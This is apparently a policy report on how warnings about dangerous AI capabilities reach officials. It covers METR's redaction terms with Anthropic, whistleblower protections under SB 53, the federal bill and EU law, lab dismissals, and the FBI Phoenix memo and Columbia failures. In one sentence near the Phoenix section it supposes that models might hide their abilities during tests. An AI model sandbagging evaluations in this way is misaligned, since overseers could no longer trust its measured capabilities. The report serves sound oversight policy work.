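METR worked under at least three sets of publication terms with Anthropic in little more than two months. For the September summary on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, and METR signed off on the result. For a review published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the assessment of 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it.

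The November terms are the best of these for an official, who would at least know that something was missing. If nobody discloses an edit, the official may not be able to tell a cautious report from one that was softened.

The developer's rights have not prevented METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February risk report and found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed, partly on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was very low. This is only a mild test of METR's freedom, because criticising a survey reveals few secrets, whereas a warning about a new and dangerous ability might consist almost entirely of information that the developer considers confidential.

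Evaluators also set their own limits on sharing information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect the developers' secrets, but a researcher with an alarming result cannot freely ask a well-connected colleague whom to call.

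The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Training a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may not be illegal, so an evaluator who reported it could not count on that protection.

Classification mostly blocks information going from the government to evaluators. An agency may know from intelligence that a hostile group is trying a technique that an evaluator has just seen a model perform, but be unable to tell the evaluator if they have no security clearance. The evaluator might then treat the result as a curiosity when the agency would consider it urgent.

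### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work.

They covered the early part of the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

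Readers could see those conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Anthropic wanted the information hidden because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is commercial but also partly about safety, since publishing methods for faster AI research could intensify the race that worries METR. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from officials who could keep it secret.

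Such secrecy can make a question look more settled to an official than it does to a company's own staff, as two versions of an Anthropic report show. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

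METR may have been able to tell an official things that it could not publish. Anthropic had shown it material including training computation in each area of research, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would score, according to METR's summary as quoted by Mowshowitz. METR also knew when unreleased models had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Some of this did reach the public, and it is not clear exactly which items Anthropic removed. The forecasts and dates would probably interest an official most, because they bear on how much time is left. A general statement that progress has doubled does not show when the next big improvement will come.

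The secret evidence would not necessarily have alarmed officials. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. A private briefing might have helped an official ask better questions without providing a firmer answer.

METR's published redaction terms concern its public posts. They do not show whether METR could brief a government in confidence, whether any official asked it to, or whether Anthropic itself gave American officials the full evidence. METR has plenty of government contacts, but contacts do not give it permission to tell officials everything. It lists a partnership with the British institute, technical assistance to the European AI Office, and membership in a NIST consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the Senate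 in September about AI agent incidents.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that the information was too sensitive to provide and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from sharing it confidentially. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

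Byrne has the stronger argument, though a parliamentary committee would not be the body responding to an emergency. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena can generally override a private confidentiality agreement, but the process is slow, and Congress has to know enough to seek one in the first place.

### One alarming result, step by step

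In a variation on the San Francisco example, a researcher at an outside evaluator, rather than the company's staff, discovers the model's skill with biological weapons on Monday 7 December. The evaluator's contract forbids it to disclose non-public information without the company's consent. The dates that follow are invented.

1. On Monday the researcher tells the evaluator's managers. They may hold the result back until somebody has repeated the test, because a false alarm would damage their reputation.
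2. On Wednesday the evaluator tells the company's safety staff. They may reply that the test was flawed, or that safeguards will block such requests before release, and ask for another week of testing.
3. On Wednesday 16 December the company's executives decide whether to tell the government. No law requires them to do so quickly, and they can end the matter here.
4. If they say no, the evaluator's directors must choose between keeping quiet and breaking the contract. Their lawyers will probably warn them of a lawsuit, and other labs may stop inviting them in.
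5. If the warning reaches CAISSI, its staff will want to repeat the test, and the company can refuse them the model. The centre's acting director or a White House official may also decide that an unconfirmed result is not worth passing on.
6. Only then does it reach someone who can brief the President, such as Jay Clayton.

If the British institute had run the test, ministers in London might have heard by Wednesday 9 December. They would then have had to decide whether to warn Washington and risk losing the company's cooperation.

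An evaluator and a developer may also agree on a test result but disagree about what it means. METR and Anthropic agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review came out on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

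Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement in the meantime. In an emergency, the developer's view would prevail by default, because the developer controls the model and access to the evidence. It would be better for officials to receive the test result immediately, along with both opinions, and have their own experts judge it.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has done the most to reduce the access gap voluntarily. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator who works in the building for months can notice things that nobody thought to test for, such as a sudden change in how researchers use a new model.

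Such an evaluator still depends on the company's permission. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests and is not obliged to repeat the arrangement. A resident inspector would be a government employee with a legal right to stay and a duty to report. The draft SAFE AI Act would create a similar role.

Both arrangements carry a risk of capture, in which evaluators come to share the outlook of the companies they check. Money is the more obvious cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, and it has raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources. The auditors whom companies hire under the White House accord will not have that financial independence. But METR still depends on labs for access, and a lab may prefer an evaluator that has been less critical of others.

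Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that publishing evidence is the best defence. If evaluators have to show their data and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She doubts that auditing is enough at present, because companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and she wants evaluators to produce new evidence as well.

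Her argument is persuasive for ordinary assessments but applies less well to the first days of an emergency, when the evidence may be instructions for a weapon. Other scientists don't scrutinize a private warning to officials, so a second qualified team should check it as soon as possible, and the evaluator should publish what it safely can afterwards.

### A contractual right to warn

A clause in the testing agreement could remove the dilemma in the fourth step above. It would let the evaluator tell named officials about a threat of grave and imminent harm, and show them the evidence, without the developer's consent. That evidence could include anything the developer had redacted from public reports. The developer would learn of the warning at the same time and could send the officials its own view. The officials would have to protect the developer's trade secrets.

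Developers might respond by showing evaluators less. They could also choose evaluators who did not ask for the clause, unless a law required it in every agreement. Even then, a company could avoid bad news by commissioning fewer tests. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, a 2025 METR paper on what companies should disclose considered a similar problem, that disclosure rules might encourage developers not to look for risks. Its suggestions included sharing some information only with government bodies or trusted intermediaries.

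These objections are a reason to keep the right narrow. Companies would have good grounds to limit evaluators' access if evaluators could use the right for every worrying score. A company would find it harder to justify refusing the clause if it covered only dangers that might kill many people within weeks.

### Testers without a contract, and evaluators with clearances

Many people who find dangerous behaviour are academics, security researchers or customers using a public model, and have no agreement with the developer. A company may close the account of somebody who tries to get around its safeguards, or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. Testers may also worry about American anti-hacking law, depending on what they did. Because of these risks, some will keep quiet about what they found.

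A legal safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith, avoid harming others and report privately and promptly. The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a tester. Requiring testers to register beforehand would help distinguish them from attackers, but it would exclude anyone who found a problem by accident, and those people would need protection for reporting it. A safe harbour also would not give testers access to models that the public cannot use.

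A few evaluators with security clearances could compare a lab's test results with intelligence and explain technical details to officials in a secure room. But clearances often take months, so the government would have to grant them before an emergency. Cleared evaluators would also have less freedom to speak publicly, and an administration that disliked their findings could try to revoke their clearances.

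Every additional person with access to a lab's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its security spending.

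## Whom can an employee of an AI company safely warn?

In California, a lab cannot legally punish staff who manage its most serious risks for warning their managers, the state Attorney General or a federal authority about them. Most other employees have this protection only when they report a violation of the law, and contractors and outside evaluators do not have it. Even a fully protected employee may not know which official to call, because the federal government has not announced a channel for urgent warnings from lab staff.

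### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal. The letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

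In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping promises not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* points out that any other lab could still propose similar contracts.

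The signatories asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained, accurately, that the signatories offered few details, but their contracts covered those details. An official can't act on a warning given only in general terms, yet an employee who describes a particular test result may be giving away a trade secret.

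The tester who made the San Francisco company's discovery about biological weapons has the same difficulty. The company owns the evidence and has probably broken no law, so the federal trade secrets law may not protect the tester for showing the evidence to an official. The tester may also never have met anyone who works in national security.

### What California protects

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the two levels of protection that SB 53 gives staff. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. An employee could therefore report that the company had missed a deadline for disclosing an incident, misled the public about a catastrophic risk or ignored its published safety framework.

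Only "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. A late change to the bill narrowed the protection to this group. Nobody yet knows how large the group is, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A researcher training a model might be the first to notice a sudden jump in its abilities but have no formal responsibility for risk.

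Contractors are outside both groups, though labs often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Evaluators are too.

The danger itself must also meet a high bar. It has to be "specific and substantial" and come from what SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage applies here too. The risk must also involve a model doing one of three things:

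- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The San Francisco discovery probably qualifies, since it concerns a biological weapon. A model that helps human hackers does not qualify, no matter how much damage they could do with it. On LawAI's reading, an Anthropic employee who told a federal official in March that criminals might use Mythos against banks would not have had this protection. This gap is hard to justify, since the Treasury Secretary was warning bank chiefs about the same model a month later.

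The numerical threshold may also deter employees, who can rarely calculate how many deaths a new ability might cause. New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person, so a lab employee in Manhattan may be safer speaking up than a colleague in San Francisco.

If the company does retaliate, the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to order it to stop. SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

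The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a lab with more than $500 million in revenue, the employee's lawsuit is a greater deterrent than the fine.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with backing from both parties. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal a model's weights, even if no theft has occurred.

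The employee could warn the appropriate government officials or someone inside the company. The Act would not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. No contract, including the kind of agreement OpenAI used in 2024, could waive the employee's rights.

As Bullock and Arnold describe it, the Act protects disclosures about a company's *failure to respond appropriately* to a danger. If the San Francisco tester called an official on Monday morning, before the company's leaders had decided what to do, its lawyers could argue that the company had not yet failed to respond, so the Act did not protect the call. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

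The Act was not yet law in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covered contractors. It is unclear whether the amendment survived that autumn's negotiations. Little time remains to pass the Act. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers, but the bill's support in both parties should help it survive the change.

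### The European rules

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation for a report. California's law does not cover relatives, and LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

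To be protected, an employee in Europe still has to report a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models, so ignoring a grave danger may be a breach. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. The directive also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public, which suits an emergency better than the American proposals do.

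These protections would do little for the tester in San Francisco, who works under California law. The AI Act also exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. An authority that receives a report generally has three months to tell the whistleblower what it has done.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53: all employees** | Employees of frontier developers, but not contractors | Violations of the law | Government agencies; managers |
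| **SB 53: covered employees** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General; a federal authority; managers; covered colleagues who can investigate |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** (a bill) | Employees; also contractors in the defence bill version | Violations, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and weak security | Appropriate government officials; people inside the company |
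| **EU whistleblower directive** | Staff, contractors, former staff, applicants and some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer; authorities; the public if the danger is imminent |

### Protection without a channel

A law against retaliation helps an employee after they have given a warning, but it does not specify whom to call or ensure that the person who answers can understand the warning and pass it on.

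Suppose the San Francisco tester is a covered employee and uses every route that SB 53 protects. The company must update the tester each month through its anonymous reporting system, so the first update could arrive in January. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline refers callers to the "appropriate government authority", but LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority", which could mean CAISSI, the FBI or the Director of National Intelligence. CAISSI's staff would understand the result best, but they cannot order the company to do anything. The White House is building a reporting system for developers, and officials have not said whether employees could use it.

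A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, suggests that insiders know their options are poor. About half of respondents doubted that they could judge whether a concern was serious. None trusted regulators to understand a concern, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

The percentages cannot be generalized to the whole industry because it is unclear how many people answered or how the group found them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be unusually worried, or unusually distrustful of officials. A result of zero is also less conclusive when the sample is small. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees trusted regulators, the share among all employees could still be as high as 14%. But even a small survey can show that a problem exists. If people interested enough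 to answer could not name anyone to help them, their less interested colleagues probably could not either.

Employees may be unsure what is serious, which is a reason to give them someone to consult early. A tester who doesn't know whether a result matters needs to talk to an expert more than to fill in a form.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

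OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

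The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, aloud but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

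In a letter published on 8 October, the three fired researchers denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that their dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence, and that OpenAI might use the affair to justify giving outside auditors less access. They urged OpenAI to honour its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

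Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private or confidential information. But it has not said publicly which disclosures broke its rules, so an employee who deals with METR next year will not know what they are allowed to share. That could make staff more cautious even if the dismissals were justified.

SB 53 does not list METR among those an employee can safely warn, because METR is not a government agency, a manager or a covered colleague. The federal bill would not clearly include it either. If Korbak's account is correct, he might have been safer taking the same information to the Attorney General than to the evaluator his employer had invited in. Lawmakers could add to the list any evaluator that already has a confidentiality agreement with the company. The company could still legally punish someone who gave an evaluator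 secrets unrelated to a danger.

### Jacob Coxon's public resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned the public in a post on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

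The post soon had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity there would vest. He therefore would not profit from that equity if Anthropic's valuation rose, which adds to his credibility, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.

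Some people at Anthropic shared his concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from within the company. Neither response shows that Anthropic had behaved recklessly. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown also fits the company's long-standing argument that one lab cannot solve the problem by stopping alone.

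The warning did reach politicians. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the warning with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). But according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" before signing the accord with AI companies on 29 September.

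A public post suited Coxon's message, which was about the direction of a whole industry, but it would have been a poor way to report the San Francisco discovery. Terrorists could learn from such a post what to look for, and neither SB 53's protections nor the federal bill would cover it. Resigning also ends an employee's access to new evidence, just when officials might have questions.

### Company hotlines

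Someone inside the company can often fix a problem fastest. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter. Both kinds of update make a concern harder to suppress.

Internal reporting works less well when the company's leaders already know about the danger and have decided to accept it. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report of 29 September that some OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. The company had paused training of its most capable models days before the report appeared, so its leaders were willing to slow down, at least after the dangers became public.

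An employee may also be punished for going over a manager's head. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about protecting model weights from espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises his account, which gives only one side. A formal right to contact the board would at least make such a reprimand harder to defend.

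In an emergency, companies should let an employee contact a board member the same day, and no one should have to finish the internal process before calling the government. SB 53 already lets staff choose between reporting internally and going to the government.

### A government hotline staffed by AI security experts

A hotline would be most useful if the person answering understood both AI and security. A general operator might hear that a model "automates research" and treat the call as a science policy matter. An expert would ask what the model had done without help, how many people had seen it, whether the company planned to use the model that week and where the records were. The expert could also tell callers when a result was ordinary, which would help the half of the survey's respondents who doubted their own judgement.

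Such a service needs someone available at night and a secure way to continue the conversation. It also needs authority to call a senior decision-maker's aide directly. Without that authority, it would have the same weakness as California's hotline, which can receive a warning but depends on another office to act on it.

Experts are expensive and the line might receive few serious calls, so a small group could take turns on call while doing other work at an agency such as CAISI. Trust is the harder problem, because employees may not call if they believe the administration is too close to their company or hostile to it. The government could reassure them by publishing how it handles reports and whom it may tell, and by letting them speak to a lawyer first.

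### Regular confidential interviews

Confidential interviews could bring out concerns that an employee would never have reported to a hotline, because the interviewer starts the conversation. Officials or independent experts would talk to a selection of staff every few months and ask what had surprised them lately and which safeguards they did not trust. If the interviewers spoke to many people, the company could not easily identify who had raised a problem.

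Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of a lab's 200 researchers know about an alarming result, and an interviewer picks 30 of the 200 at random each quarter. The interviewer would have about an 81% chance of meeting at least one of the ten in each round. But if the result appeared at a random time, the next round would be more than six weeks away on average. Interviews are therefore better for finding slow-building problems than for reporting an emergency. They could also introduce staff to an official to call between rounds.

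Employees might still say nothing, especially if a company lawyer sat in or managers chose whom to interview. The interviewer should choose the employees and speak to each one alone. A lab could refuse the whole arrangement under current law, so the government would have to negotiate it or persuade Congress to require it.

### Anonymity, malicious reports and secrets

An employee who warns anonymously may still be identified. If six people saw a test result, the company can question all six, and its computer logs may show who opened the file. Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel in "good faith", but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore be identified and lose their job. LawAI points out this mismatch, and lawmakers could fix it by protecting everyone who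 uses the channel in good faith.

Officials also find an anonymous tip harder to follow up. A system that gives the caller a code name and a way to receive questions would help, as would letting the caller reveal their name to one official who keeps it secret.

Some reports will be malicious. A dismissed employee might want revenge, or a rival's friend might hope to delay a release. A reasonable-belief standard denies protection to anyone who knowingly invents a danger. Most lab employees who hold shares also stand to lose money if a warning stops a profitable model. The remedy is to treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Requiring proof would exclude most honest employees too, because the company holds the records.

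The concern about secrets is more serious, because an employee trying to prevent harm could expose a weapon recipe or a competitor's methods. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill strikes a sensible balance by limiting protected disclosures to officials and people inside the company. In the San Francisco case, the tester could begin by telling a cleared official what kind of weapon was involved, which model had helped and where the company kept the test records, without handing over any files. The official would then need a way to obtain those records, because a company that wanted to keep the result quiet could refuse to provide them.

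## How does a warning get from technical staff to someone who can decide?

An engineer or evaluator who finds something alarming can rarely tell a senior decision-maker directly. The news usually passes through several other people first, and any of them can delay it, soften it or set it aside. Official inquiries into failures at the FBI in 2001 and NASA in 2003 describe how this happens even when the people in between are competent and hard-working.

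### Who knows, who decides and who translates

In the San Francisco example, the tester knows which questions the model answered, how often it made mistakes and how thoroughly anyone has checked the result. The tester probably has no security clearance, knows nobody at the White House and is too junior to call a meeting. The National Security Adviser can call one within the hour, but may have only ten minutes for the matter and no training in biology or machine learning.

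Somebody therefore has to translate the technical findings for officials, perhaps a manager at CAISI or a White House aide. Wasil and colleagues propose an emergency preparedness office whose staff would include experts in AI, risk management and defence and would alert the President's advisers. Whoever does the job has to understand the evidence well enough to answer the first few questions about it, and the government well enough to know what the official can order. A benchmark score means little to a National Security Adviser, so the translator has to explain what somebody could now do with the model. The translator also has to include the tester's doubts, which is harder because a confident summary is easier to write and to read.

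A usable warning fits on one page. For the San Francisco discovery it might contain the following, with invented details:

- **Observation.** On Monday 7 December, the model guided an untrained person through most of the steps of making a biological weapon, in a test that used harmless substitutes. Only the company's staff can use the model.
- **Confidence.** One team has run the test once. The testers think there is about an 80% chance that a second team would get the same result.
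- **Time left.** The company plans to give 400 more employees access on Friday 11 December.
- **Options.** The company could postpone the wider access, which would cost it a few days' work. The government could help to guard the weights. Both could wait for a second test, which would take until Thursday.
- **Who can verify it.** CAISSI's evaluators could repeat the test if the company let them use the model. The page gives the tester's name and telephone number.

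The time limit shows whether officials can wait for better evidence. The telephone number lets them check the claim with the person who made it, without sending questions back through everyone who handled the report.

### Why long chains lose warnings

Suppose five people stand between the tester and the National Security Adviser, and each has an 80% chance of passing the report on. The report then reaches the Adviser about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three people in between, it arrives about 51% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real people pass on some kinds of report far more readily than others.

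Either shortening the chain or making each person in it more reliable would help. If each of the five passed the report on with a probability of 0.95, it would arrive about 77% of the time, which is better than cutting the chain to three people who behave as before. Delays also add up, so if each of the five keeps the report for a day and a half, the Adviser sees it after more than a week.

The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently, which is unlikely if they have similar training and read the same comments. In the extreme case where all five would judge every report identically, the others would pass on whatever the first person passed on, and 80% of reports would arrive. But the missing 20% would be the reports that look unimportant to everyone in that line of work, and these could easily include a finding that a model speeds up AI research.

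### The Phoenix memo

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, noticed that an unusual number of people under investigation in Arizona were studying aviation. He wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools so that they could later attack civil aviation. Among other things, he asked headquarters to consider contacting the schools, consulting other intelligence agencies and seeking visa records.

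Williams addressed the memo to eight people by name at headquarters and in New York. Only three of them read it before the attacks of 11 September, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005). The FBI's computer system listed the memo only for the person assigned to deal with it. Everyone else had to search for it, because the system did not alert people to documents that bore their names.

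The memo then moved as follows:

- **10 July.** Williams dates the memo and marks it "routine".
- **27 July.** The Phoenix office enters it in the computer system, 17 days later.
- **30 July.** A clerk assigns it to an analyst in a headquarters unit on radical fundamentalism. She thinks it belongs to the bin Laden unit.
- **7 August.** An analyst in the bin Laden unit agrees to take it over and do some research. The first analyst closes the task in the system, because her unit chief wants staff to close tasks promptly.
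- **11 September.** The second analyst has not begun the research.

No supervisor at headquarters read the memo. The second analyst described it briefly to her acting unit chief, who agreed that she should do some research first. She spent the following weeks on work that seemed more urgent, including several threats of imminent attack. The bureau had a separate division for studying broad patterns, but its only specialist on bin Laden had moved to another unit in July. In New York, an agent on the bin Laden squad read the memo and thought the theory was wrong. He didn't tell Williams, so Williams had no chance to answer him. Williams did not call to ask what had happened to his request.

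Nobody with authority over the matter ever rejected the memo. It went no further because analysts set their own priorities without a supervisor's review, a common problem in overloaded offices, and because the system recorded the task as closed before anyone had done the work, which is easier to fix. After the attacks, the head of the section ordered staff to assign such tasks to supervisors as well as analysts.

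In hindsight, the memo looks more like a warning of the attacks than it was. Williams called it a hunch, knew of no specific plot and expected an answer to take at least a couple of months. He was thinking of people who might sabotage aircraft or plant explosives on them, and he focused on aviation colleges more than flight schools. The analysts also had reasons for doubt, since students from the Middle East had long come to the United States for cheaper and better training. The computer system allowed 60 days for a task by default, so a reply could have met the deadline and still come two weeks after the attacks.

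The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI should have analysed the memo and shared it with other agencies, but could not say that this would have exposed the plot. The bureau's files contained related reports that nobody had connected, such as a 1998 tip about a plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives into the World Trade Center. An analyst with time to look might have found them, along with many reports that led nowhere.

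A similar memo about AI might come from an evaluator who suspects that several companies' models have started hiding their abilities during tests. There would be no deadline or victim, so a busy office would probably deal with a current cyberattack first.

### The Columbia image requests

The day after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, NASA engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of foam had struck the left wing, but they could not tell how badly the wing was damaged. The military had telescopes and satellites that might photograph the shuttle in orbit. By 21 January engineers and managers had asked for pictures three times, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), but NASA never obtained any. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing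 all seven astronauts.

The first request for pictures went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, on 17 January. On 22 January he called a Defense Department representative, and the military began to plan for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers overseeing the flight, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they did not know of one. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the foam strike, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

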